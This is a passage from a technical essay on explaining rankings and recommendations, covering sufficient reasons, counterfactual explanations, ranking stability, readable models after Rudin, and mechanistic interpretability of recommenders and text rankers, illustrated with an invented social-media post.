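The smallest changes for post A are {L}, {N} and {R, D}. Each includes at least one member of every sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this is always the case. If a change leaves a sufficient reason intact, that reason still guarantees the old result. If a change includes a member of every sufficient reason, the unchanged facts no longer guarantee the old result, so some new values for the changed features will alter it.

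A *hitting set* of a list of sets shares at least one member with every set on the list. The smallest changes are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the smallest changes. The author can check the second relation by picking one feature from each of the smallest changes, {L}, {N} and {R, D}, which gives the sufficient reasons {L, N, R} and {L, N, D}.

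*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes a less symmetrical case, in which a college rejects an applicant who has a test score below 1450 and a medium grade average, and who failed both the essay and the interview. The rejection has two sufficient reasons: the failed essay and the failed interview, or the failed interview together with the test score and the grades. Passing the interview would therefore have been enough for admission, but passing the essay would have helped only together with a better score or better grades.

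The theorem builds on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty devices, so Ignatiev and colleagues could adapt existing algorithms to list both kinds of explanation. They also found a strong correlation between the smallest changes and the output of SHAP. For post A, both methods put the link and the new account first, provided that the Shapley shares divide A's place below B rather than its lost points.

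The conversion needs the whole list, because an author told only "remove the link" cannot infer that the account's age also mattered.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth combine all the sufficient reasons into a single statement, which they call the *complete reason*. It joins the sufficient reasons with "or". For post A it is

$$(L\wedge N\wedge R)\vee(L\wedge N\wedge D)\;=\;L\wedge N\wedge(R\vee D),$$

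where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". In words, A ranks below B since it has a link and comes from a new account and, on top of that, either a user reported it or its text is a near-duplicate. For a given model and input there is only one complete reason, apart from different ways of writing the same logical content. Attribution offers nothing comparable without a choice of baseline.

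They are stricter about the word "because", allowing it only if the decision has a single sufficient reason. A has more than one, so strictly we can't say that A ranks below B *because* of any list of its features. If A's text were original, {L, N, R} would be its only sufficient reason and "because" would be correct. Oddly, then, a post with fewer faults can have a clearer reason for its low rank. They do allow "even if" statements, such as "A would rank below B even if nobody had reported it, because it has a link, a new account and near-duplicate text."

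The full set of sufficient reasons also gives a test for discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as ethnicity, would alter it, and they prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Suppose a platform had promised not to count reports. A's place below B would pass the test, since {L, N, D} contains no report. The model would still fail, because {L, N, R} contains one. If A had original text, it would rank below B with the report and above B without it.

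A complete reason can be far too long to read. Suppose a post has twenty small faults and ranks below its rival as long as any ten of them remain. This ranking has 184,756 sufficient reasons, but one can state the complete reason briefly as "at least ten of these twenty faults". The length of a complete reason thus depends on whether the language of the explanation has a short phrase that fits the model, and there may be no such phrase for a large neural network.

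A related problem is that sufficient reasons can be too specific when a feature has many values. Suppose a model treats every account under 30 days old as new. A sufficient reason for a post from a three-day-old account would mention an age of three days, although "under 30 days" guarantees the same result and tells the post's author more. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes *general* sufficient reasons, which allow weaker, more informative conditions like this one.

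A guarantee normally covers every combination of features, including combinations that never occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) limits the guarantee to possible inputs, which can make the reasons shorter. If only new accounts ever posted links, {L, R} and {L, D} would each be enough to keep A below B. But the account's age would then disappear from the reasons, although the model uses it. The complete reason is thus unique only after somebody has decided which inputs count as possible.

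### Rivals that move and histories that change

All of this assumes that B's score stays at 4. Suppose B's author improves that post and its score rises to 5, while post A and the model stay the same. Removing A's link still brings A to 4.5, but that is no longer enough, and every smallest change now involves two features. The sufficient reasons become {R, D}, {L, N, R} and {L, N, D}. The link and the new account used to belong to every sufficient reason, but now the report and the near-duplicate text are enough without them.

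A fuller answer to why a model ranked A above B would include facts about B. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) gives a logical definition of answers to questions of the form "Why P but not Q?". These answers state causes for both P and Q and compare them.

In a personalised ranking, one can also keep both items fixed and change the viewer's history. This suits models like X's, because the posts or films in a history are among the few inputs a person can recognise.

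Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, looked for the past choices that put one recommendation above another. They trained two kinds of recommender on each of three datasets, covering MovieLens films, Yahoo music and Pinterest images. For every test user, they paired the top recommendation with a random one from places 2 to 10. A separate neural network scored each item in the user's history by how much it favoured the first recommendation over the second. They then deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the history, then the highest-scoring fifth, and so on until the order of the pair reversed.

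Their best method reversed the order of the pair for 77 to 92 percent of users, depending on the data and the recommender, and needed 7 to 24 deletions on average. In an example with an invented user, *Alien* ranked above *Braveheart*, and deleting *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* put *Braveheart* ahead.

These averages leave out the users whose pair never reversed. They are also a poor measure of the smallest possible change, because the average MovieLens history holds 95 films and the first step deletes nine or ten of them. Some of the deletions are also unconvincing as reasons, since few people will find it enlightening that a user would have had to dislike several of the most popular films ever made. When Varasteh and colleagues barred the most popular 15 percent of items, the share of reversed pairs fell from 93 to 81 percent for one of the film recommenders, and from 87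 to 24 percent for one of the music recommenders. They add that some reversals may be impossible. For example, there may be no realistic edit to a history that would rank an Iranian art film above *Barbie* in a recommender trained on general American taste.

A user may instead ask why an item made the list, or why the whole list looks as it does. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven counterfactual methods on six recommenders and three datasets, using 500 random users per evaluation. The table shows how often three of the methods pushed a recommended item out of the top three, and how many deletions they made on average. The recommender in the table is matrix factorisation, which represents users and items as short lists of numbers and multiplies them.

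| Method | Films (MovieLens) | Music (Yahoo) | Fashion (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 14%, 10.3 deletions | 17%, 4.0 | 21%, 0.4 |
| ACCENT | 18%, 1.0 | 27%, 0.9 | 26%, 0.5 |
| LXR | 81%, 11.2 | 71%, 2.5 | 74%, 1.8 |

Neither LXR nor ACCENT reliably finds the smallest change. LXR, which Varasteh and colleagues extended for their pairs, succeeds far more often than ACCENT but deletes more items. In this test it deleted every item above a fixed level of importance, without checking whether fewer deletions would be enough. ACCENT adds deletions step by step and usually stops at one, which mostly fails.

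Nguyen and colleagues also looked for a single set of deletions that would displace the whole top three. On average, LXR displaced 79 percent of those films with 16.4 deletions, only about five more than for a single film. This suggests that the same past choices support several recommendations at once.

Results were worse for recommenders that work on the whole network of users and items, where an explanation may also delete other people's choices. On the film and music data, the two most effective methods for these recommenders sometimes deleted tens of thousands of them. Such a large set of deletions is a true counterfactual, but no user could read it as a reason.

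### How firmly an item holds its place

If almost any small change would reverse an order, a counterfactual explanation of it will be correct but trivial. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) measures how easily small changes reorder a ranking. The user decides how much an item's figures could reasonably vary and how many places, $k$, the item may move. A change counts as safe if neither it nor any smaller change moves the item more than $k$ places. The item's *local stability* is the proportion of reasonable changes that are safe.

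Campbell trained a model to imitate a sports website's ranking of 100 basketball players from five season statistics, and let each statistic vary by about 5 percent of the largest difference between players. Nikola Jokić ranked first, but his local stability for keeping exactly that place was only 0.02. For example, he would have ranked second with ten more points than the 2,085 he scored that season, three fewer rebounds, and about one fewer each of assists, steals and blocks. Even with two places of leeway, his stability was only 0.36.

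A ranking of computer science departments was more stable at the top, where Carnegie Mellon and Illinois kept first and second place under every reasonable change that the program tried. Lower down, Georgia Tech leads Stanford by only 11.58 to 11.56, and Stanford's stability in its exact place was 0.000007. ShaRP attributes Georgia Tech's lead to systems research. That may well be the correct reason, but a few more papers from Stanford could erase the lead.

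### Properties that no method can combine

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formalizes nine properties people want from a counterfactual explanation as axioms and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. All seven include *success*, the requirement that every question get an answer. Some of the conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, an explanation cannot consist only of facts that are true of the input and also only of facts that are not.

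A small example of theirs shows why other conflicts matter in practice. A program uses the temperature and a friend's favourite activity to decide where to take the friend. It picks the beach whenever the day is hot. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

If an explanation must name present facts whose change would alter the result *whatever* replaced them, a method will sometimes have no explanation to give. For example, the program picks the cinema for a freezing day and a friend who likes reading. A hot day would change that result, but a mild one would not. A friend who likes skiing would change it, but one who likes climbing would not. Changing both facts does not always alter the result either, because the program also picks the cinema for a mild day and a friend who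 likes skiing.

People with the same result cannot always get the same explanation if it must consist of facts that are true of each of them. The program sends both the climber on a mild day and the skier on a freezing day to the mountain, but they have no facts in common.

It is also not always possible to name new values that would change the result for everyone who adopted them. Suppose a program accepts people who meet exactly one of two conditions. Someone who meets neither can get in by meeting the first, but a person who already meets the second would be rejected for meeting the first as well.

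A method that always returns an answer can still guarantee that the new values would change the result for this one input if everything else stayed the same. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods give this guarantee, which is the weakest. Post A is an easy case because its features are yes-or-no and each can only lower the score. Any post without a link loses at most 5.5 points and therefore beats B, so "remove the link" is good advice for every post. Few real models are this simple. A lender who has to give every rejected applicant a counterfactual will usually have to accept the weak guarantee, and should not word it as a general rule.

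### Changes that nobody can make

The person who receives a counterfactual must be able to act on it, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows how easily this goes wrong. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and the lender tells a rejected applicant that another $5,000 of income would have been enough. This counterfactual holds length of employment fixed, but it would change whether the applicant switched jobs or waited for a raise. Moving to a better-paid job would reset it to zero, so the lender might refuse again. Waiting for a raise would increase it, so a raise of less than $5,000 would be enough.

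Post A has the same problem. The author cannot make the account older today or withdraw somebody else's report. Removing the link is easy, but the link may be the point of the post. The author could instead delete the post and publish it again in new words. If reports attach to a post and not to its author, this single action removes both R and D. The change that alters the most features may then be the easiest to make, and a method that minimises the number of features would never return it.

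Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what those people can change. They decline to model how one feature affects another, partly because such models are hard to build and partly because some uses don't need them. For example, if the platform has mistakenly recorded an old account as new, the author needs to know how that entry affected the result with everything else fixed, and {N} is the right answer.

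An institution that offers several counterfactuals chooses which ones to offer. Barocas and colleagues point out that this choice gives it power over the person receiving the explanation, and that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model the institution wanted to keep secret.

### The price of a guarantee

For post A's model, finding a sufficient reason takes four runs. The program starts with all four features fixed and tries to release them one at a time. Each feature can only lower the score, so the result is most at risk when every released feature is absent. Without D, the score is 3, which keeps A below B, so D can be released. Without R as well, the score is 6, which is too high, so R must stay fixed. The same test keeps N and L, which leaves {L, N, R}. If the program had tried R first, it would have returned {L, N, D}. A program that stops at one sufficient reason gives the author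 a correct answer, but the order of testing determines which one.

In most models a feature can help in one context and hurt in another. The worst combination of the released features then can't be identified in advance, so the program has to rule out all of them. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard if the model can take any form, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Amgoud and Cooper show that finding a smallest counterfactual change is also NP-hard in general. They also show that, for yes-or-no features, a program can find a change with no unnecessary part using at most one call per feature to a *SAT solver*, a tool that decides whether a logical formula can be true. This bound doesn't apply to finding the change with the fewest features or the shortest distance.

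Darwiche and Hirth avoid some of this difficulty by first converting the model into a particular kind of logical circuit. They can then compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, even when it represents a huge number of sufficient reasons. People have built such circuits for some Bayesian networks and some types of neural network. The conversion becomes the hard step, and extracting the individual sufficient reasons remains difficult even from a convenient circuit or a decision tree.

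A history of 95 films has about $4\times10^{28}$ subsets. Varasteh and colleagues tried ten of them per user, on modest recommenders with a few thousand films. They suggest checking in future work how far their answers are from the smallest by running brute-force searches on small datasets. These methods seem unable to find an exact sufficient reason for one decision by a large ranking transformer like X's, although hardness in the worst case doesn't prove that every large model is intractable.

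The usual solution is to accept a guarantee that holds with high probability. Exact local stability is also intractable to compute, so Campbell estimates it from random samples, with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the changes counted as safe really are. By the paper's formula, one such check takes about 15,000 random changes, however complicated the ranking function is. Up to one in twenty of the "safe" changes may still move the item too far, without warning to anyone whose case is among them, and there is a 5 percent chance that the true share is higher.

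A probabilistic sufficient reason has to keep A below B only in most cases. The link and the new account keep A below B unless both the report and the near-duplicate text are absent. If each of those is present half the time, independently of the other, {L, N} works in 75 percent of cases, and the author gets a shorter reason than either of the exact ones. But if users report 1 percent of posts and 10 percent are near-duplicates, again independently, {L, N} works in only about 11 percent of cases. An exact sufficient reason holds whatever the other posts are like, but a probabilistic one depends on which posts somebody chose to compare A with, just as the Shapley shares depended on the baseline.

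## The rationale as the rule of a model built to be read

The calculations about post A have been easy because the whole rule for scoring it fits on one line. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision has serious consequences, institutions should use a model whose rule people can read like this, rather than explain an opaque one afterwards. The rule that produced a decision would then be the reason for it.

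### Why an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, treats a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is right in 90 percent of cases, a person who receives it can't tell whether their case is among the other 10 percent.

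Post A is one of the unlucky cases. If all 16 combinations of its features count equally, the plain sum that best fits its model is

$$11-2L-2N-3R-2.5D.$$

These are the deductions that LIME found from evenly drawn copies of the post. The formula puts the post on the correct side of B in 12 of the 16 combinations, but it would mislead A's author. By the formula, A would score 4.5 without the report, which is enough to pass B, and only 3.5 without the link. In the real model, A would score 3.5 without the report and 4.5 without the link.

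Suppose the platform ranked posts by the plain sum instead of its model. Removing the report would then change the ranking as the formula implies, because the formula would be the exact rule for ranking posts. The same formula is misleading as an explanation of the old model, which is why Rudin wants the readable model to make the decision.

An imitation can also agree with a model while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The formula used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She also objects that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but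 many may not know this because they can't see the rule.

The argument is weaker against explanations that do not imitate the model. The counterfactual "Without its link, A would rank above B" is true without reproducing the whole model. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for other reasons. The smallest change needed to alter the outcome may differ from person to person, and a judge who knows something that isn't in the data can't work out from a counterfactual how much that information should change the score.

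Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, the readable models performed just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

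Her theoretical reason is that a finite dataset usually leaves many models about equally accurate. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Finding it can be hard. Her algorithms look for the model with the smallest value of

$$\text{error rate}+\lambda\times\text{size},$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy one would give up to make the model one term shorter. With $\lambda=0.01$, a further rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. This problem is computationally hard in general, but the search for the Florida rules took less than a minute.

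Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for data that already come as meaningful features, such as age or the number of past arrests. Ranking models often have to handle text, images and browsing histories as well, and readable designs differ in how they do so.

### A curve for every feature

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, built a ranker that computes a score by adding up points from small neural networks, one for each feature. In a hotel search, one network might take only the price as input and another only the distance. Because each network has a single input, anyone can plot it as a curve that shows exactly what the network does.

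Facts about the search itself, such as the user's region, need different treatment. They are the same for every hotel in the list, so adding points for them would raise all the scores equally and leave the order unchanged. The model uses them to set the weight of each curve instead. The difference between hotels $a$ and $b$ is then

$$s(a)-s(b)=\sum_j w_j(q)\,\bigl[f_j(a_j)-f_j(b_j)\bigr],$$

where $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the two hotels' values of that feature, and $w_j(q)$ is the curve's weight in search $q$. The reader can see how many points of the lead come from price and how many from distance. Each feature's share is the same in whatever order the features join, and hotel $b$ serves as the baseline. For a comparison of two items, an additive model therefore settles the division that Shapley's formula had to settle by an assumption of fairness.

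It can do so only because no two features ever act together. Post A's rule penalises a link only when the account is new, and no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce that. *ILMART* (Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the restriction a little. It first grows decision trees that each use one feature. It then grows some tiny two-feature trees to find which pairs help most, and discards these trees. Finally, it adds new trees that may use only the chosen pairs, of which there are at most 50. The reader gets a curve for each feature and a heat map for each pair. The link and the new account would share a heat map showing a 4-point deduction in one corner, and it would again be unclear how to split those points between them.

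Readers can inspect every part of such a model, but there may be too many parts to take in. On Web30K, a public collection of search data from Microsoft, ILMART's model has 79 curves and 46 heat maps, whereas Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once. Readers also need to know what the features mean. Yahoo's public ranking data has about 700 features, and Yahoo doesn't disclose what any of them mean, so readers of an additive model trained on this data can see each exact curve but don't know what quantity it describes.

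### Choosing the text before scoring it

For web pages and posts, *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2023) makes a different part of the calculation visible, namely the sentences the ranker receives. The model, Select-And-Rank, splits a document into sentences, scores each one for relevance to the query, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A ranker then scores the document using only the query and these sentences. Someone who searches for how long to hold the bow pose in yoga can see the chosen sentences highlighted on the page and know that the ranker never received the rest.

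The selector is trained without labels showing which sentences are right. In the version that trains both parts together, it learns from the quality of the final ranking. The usual training methods can't handle an all-or-nothing choice between keeping and dropping a sentence, so during training the model gives sentences partial weights.

Leonhardt and colleagues write that each prediction can be "unambiguously attributed to a reason or rationale". This is true of which sentences the ranker's evidence came from, but not of why the selector preferred those sentences or how the ranker used them, because the selector and the ranker are usually both neural networks. If a page ranks low, the highlighting would look the same whether the sentences contradicted the query or were merely irrelevant to it.

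Training the two parts together could make this worse. Suppose the selector learned to pick the copyright notice from every page it considered irrelevant, and the ranker learned to give these notices a low score. The ranker would have used only the notice, but the selector would have made the decision. A simpler selector reduces this risk. Leonhardt and colleagues consider one that picks the sentences that share the most distinctive words with the query, and anyone can check that choice by counting.

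### Passing through quantities with names

A model can also calculate in two stages, with a network that estimates a set of named quantities and a simple formula that combines them. In a version Rudin describes for recognising birds, the network compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and the model adds up the weighted similarities to decide on the species. The reader sees the matching parts and the weights the model used in that decision. The reader can't see how the network measures similarity, but can still look at the two heads and judge whether they are alike.

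X's ranking score has the same structure, and its named quantities are the actions a viewer might take. In the earlier example, a viewer's possible like added 0.05 to a post's score. If the model also predicts a 2 percent chance of a reply, that adds 0.10 under the August weights, so the predicted chance of a reply is the main reason for the post's score. This explanation is exact and needs no baseline other than zero.

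The formula doesn't tell the author why the model expects a reply. The 2 percent came from a transformer that had processed the viewer's history. The author can't check it by looking, as one can with the sparrow's head, because this viewer will either reply or not. It is also a forecast about the viewer, which doesn't tell the author what in the post led to it. Even when someone actually reports a post, the report affects the score only through the predictions. According to Antipov, X's comments in the code explain that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. The weights don't show how large that effect is for a given viewer.

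This readable last step predates the present model. Twitter, as X was then called, published a formula of the same kind in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes it as the first from a major social media platform. By the Institute's account, the formula already multiplied its weights by probabilities predicted by machine-learned models, although a researcher interviewed by Engadget remembered the older system as scoring posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies.

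The named quantities can also be other people or businesses. Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026), in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, use similar users and similar businesses to predict how a user of the review site Yelp will rate a business. Their model shows how much weight each of these neighbours got, and how far observable attributes contributed to that weight. The model uses the weights to average the neighbours' embeddings, so a reader learns which neighbours influenced the prediction and why they got their weight, but not what they contributed.

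### Printing the rule for post A

If the platform prints post A's scoring rule, it leaves nothing out. The author can recompute the score, try any change, and work out the Shapley shares and the sufficient reasons. But the author asked why A ranks below B, and someone still has to choose an answer from the rule. It could be the combination of the link and the new account, which carries the largest deduction, 4 points; the report, which has the largest Shapley share when measured from an old account; or the link alone, which the author can most easily change.

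Even the largest deduction depends on how the platform writes the rule. It could equally print

$$s(A)=10-4L+4L(1-N)-3R-2.5D,$$

which gives every post the same score as before. In words, a link costs 4 points, and old accounts get them back. The link now has a line to itself, and it is the largest deduction. If L and N change places in the formula, being new costs 4 points, and accounts that post no link get them back. The main reason is then the account's age.

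The Florida rules have the same problem. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences matches the first rule, so a program that reports the rule it applied would give his age and sex as the reason. His record alone would have led to the same prediction. If the rule about prior offences came first, every prediction would stay the same, but the program would give his record as the reason.

### What readability costs

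Defenders of large models reply that opacity is acceptable if it leads to better rankings. Ranking benchmarks give them some support. The table shows NDCG for the top ten results on Web30K, as a percentage.

| Test by | Model | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | One small network per feature | 45.1 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Opaque neural network | 47.3 |
| Lucchese and colleagues | One small network per feature | 45.7 |
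| Lucchese and colleagues | Trees with one feature each | 47.1 |
| Lucchese and colleagues | The same, plus 46 pairs | 49.6 |
| Lucchese and colleagues | Unrestricted trees (LambdaMART) | about 52 |

The same design scored 45.1 in one paper and 45.7 in the other, so comparisons are safest within a paper. In each, the best readable model scores a little over 2 points, or about 5 percent, below the opaque one. Allowing 46 pairs of features recovers about half of what the single-feature trees lose. This suggests that much of the loss comes from excluding interactions between features, and that a designer can choose how much of it to accept.

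Select-And-Rank appears to sacrifice less ranking performance. With 20 selected sentences, it matched and sometimes beat models that used the whole document. But it also explains less to the reader, because its ranker remains opaque. A 20-sentence selection will also include the whole of most social media posts.

There appears to be no published comparison from 2025 or 2026 between a readable and an opaque ranker at the scale of a large platform. *DenoiseRank* (2026), which introduces a new opaque ranker, still uses Web30K and similar collections from Yahoo and the search engine Istella. Leng and colleagues found their model about as accurate as strong competitors, but they tested it on Yelp data from one Canadian province and one American state. Zhuang and colleagues at Google trained readable models on logs from the Chrome Web Store, where weighting the curves by context raised NDCG from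 38.9 to 42.8, but they reported no score for an opaque model on the same logs. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a feed like X's would lose with a readable model. The loss could be much larger than 5 percent, since X's model works from histories and embeddings, which have no named features to plot.

The defence is strongest for feeds, where a worse ranking affects every user and a single mistake does little harm. Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also advises against black boxes for those decisions, but it classes online advertising as low-stakes. The FICO result suggests that a lender with a table of meaningful features may gain nothing from an opaque model.

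Accuracy on a fixed dataset can also understate the value of readability. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

Companies have other motives for opacity. COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, but Rudin points out that few customers would pay for three rules they could apply themselves. Companies also want to stop people from gaming scores. Rudin answers that people can raise a well-designed score only by really improving, as when somebody becomes more creditworthy. This is less convincing for spam, because a spammer who knows the filter's rule can reword the message to get past it. According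 to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X gave this kind of reason for withholding the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule violations. But this is a reason to keep a rule secret, and it applies even if the rule is simple enough for anyone to understand.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. She also proposes, less strictly, that organisations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would fit the argument of those who defend black boxes on grounds of accuracy, because accuracy can justify opacity only if somebody has built a readable model and measured the difference.

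## The rationale as the computation inside the network

Even an opaque network computes each score in definite steps. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what those steps are in a trained network. Its supporters hold that the true reason for a ranking is the chain of steps that produced the scores, and that researchers can find this chain by changing individual parts of the network and measuring the effect on the output.

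Post A shows what this could add. The platform could print A's rule in two ways that gave the same scores, so a reader had no grounds for choosing between them. A network has to calculate the rule in one particular way. Its basic parts, *neurons*, each add up weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called ReLU. One network might calculate

$$h=\text{ReLU}(L+N-1),\qquad s=10-4h-3R-2.5D,$$

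where $h$ is 1 only for a link from a new account. Another might calculate

$$g=\text{ReLU}(L-N),\qquad s=10-4L+4g-3R-2.5D,$$

where $g$ is 1 only for a link from an old account, and refunds the 4 points. Both give the same score for all 16 combinations of features, so nobody can tell them apart by querying them. Someone with access to the neurons can. Forcing $h$ to 0 raises A's score from 0.5 to 4.5, which puts it above B, whereas forcing $g$ to 0 changes nothing, because $g$ is already 0 for A. In the first network A lost 4 points to a detector for the combination, and in the second it lost them to the link.

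*CircuitKIT* (2026) defines a *circuit* as the part of a network that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. Researchers usually look for one by *activation patching*. They run the network on one input, replace one part's output with its value on a second input, and measure how much the result changes. The finding depends on the second input, so this method still requires choosing a baseline. If the second input is the same post from an old account, patching $h$ restores 4 points to A. If it is some other post with a link and a new account, $h$ is 1 in both runs, so patching it has no effect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that results also vary with the size of the patched part and the measure of the effect.

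### Why a single neuron rarely means one thing

Real networks seldom contain a neuron as easy to interpret as $h$. A recommender may represent a user's history with 64 numbers, although films differ in far more than 64 properties. Most of these properties play no part in a given history, so the network can give each property its own direction in the space of 64 numbers and let the directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. Each neuron then contributes to many properties, and its value has no single meaning.

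In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced the effect on purpose. They trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer respond at a time, which pushed each neuron to specialise. They then trained a dense layer to imitate the specialised one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the specialised neurons. A second language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which passages would activate that neuron, a task where guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the specialised neurons, but only 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary network that modelled the stories equally well.

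### Rewriting an activation as labelled units

For networks that already exist, researchers try to undo the mixing with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, small network that takes an *activation*, the list of numbers $x$ at some point in the first network, and rewrites it as a much longer list $h(x)$ that consists mostly of zeros. It then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$h(x)=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W'h(x)+b'.$$

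Training looks for the weights $W$ and $W'$ and the constants $b$ and $b'$ that minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises active units. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a less accurate $\hat{x}$. Each unit has a direction, its column of $W'$, and $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the directions of the active units plus a constant.

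Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a three-layer transformer that predicts which film a user will watch next. The transformer was trained only on MovieLens viewing histories, without genres or titles. They rewrote its 64-number activations with 2,048 units and labelled units by their correlation with genres. The best unit for each genre correlated with it at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.20 for the best original neuron. Other units responded to Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series, or films from the 1980s.

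A correlation doesn't show that the network uses a unit, so the next step is to change the unit's value and let the rest of the network run. One user's recommendations were all science fiction films. Setting the science-fiction unit to 0 removed some of them from the list, which is evidence that the unit helped put them there but wasn't the only cause. Klenitskiy and colleagues removed them all by setting the unit to −2, a value it can never reach by itself because ReLU allows no negative values. That result shows how to control the network rather than how it made the original list. Most of the study describes the model in general, but the test at 0 explains part of a single result.

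### Steering recommenders

*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) adds a sparse autoencoder to two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, which compress a user's choices into a short list of numbers and predict further choices from it. With 32 active units, ELSA kept 95 percent of its original recall, the share of held-out choices that it recovers. The paper labels units with tags that users had given to films, and raises the unit for a tag to get more films of that kind. Raising the "David Lynch" unit brought *Mulholland Drive* into the recommendations for someone who liked classic Hollywood films. Steering worked much less well on MultVAE, where many tags shared the same most representative unit. The study explains what the units do in general, but the units that a person's history activates could become part of an explanation for that person.

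In *From Insight to Intervention* (2026), Ahmadov and Mansoury looked for the source of *popularity bias*, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. They invented users who had chosen only very popular items and others who had chosen only very unpopular ones, and measured how differently each unit responded to the two groups. They then lowered the activations of the units that favoured popular items and raised those of the others.

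One control made changes of the same size to randomly chosen units, and another added random noise to the targeted units. On MovieLens, the targeted changes raised the share of films that appeared in at least five recommendation lists to 57 percent, compared with 47 to 48 percent in the controls. On restaurant data from Yelp, the difference was about 2 percentage points, and under the strictest rule for selecting units, changing random units worked slightly better. The evidence that the targeted units encode popularity is good for the films and weak for the restaurants. In both cases, it explains a general tendency of the model but not why a particular item ranked first for a particular person.

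The same is true of *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026), which changed units linked to women's clothing in a recommender for Amazon's fashion products. This shifted the balance of men's and women's products in the lists but left most of the recommendations in place.

Two other projects label units that are further from the ranking decision. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes users by habits such as gardening, so its units explain what a system has recorded about someone but not how it ranked anything. *SAERec* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes units from embeddings of product reviews, has a language model name them, and builds a recommender that uses the ones closest to each user's history. The labels describe the reviews but don't explain how the recommender's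 attention combines the units.

### Term matching inside a text ranker

*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a ranking circuit. It found that a version of MiniLM, a small transformer that scores a document for a search query, works much like BM25, the classic search-engine formula. BM25 counts how often the query's words occur in a document, gives less credit for each further repetition and for matches in long documents, and gives rare words more weight.

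They began with pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For a query about Quebec, for example, the second document repeated the word "Quebec" at the end. They copied the outputs of individual *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that compute attention, from the run on the second document into the run on the first. To trace a route, they let each copied output affect only one later part and held the rest fixed.

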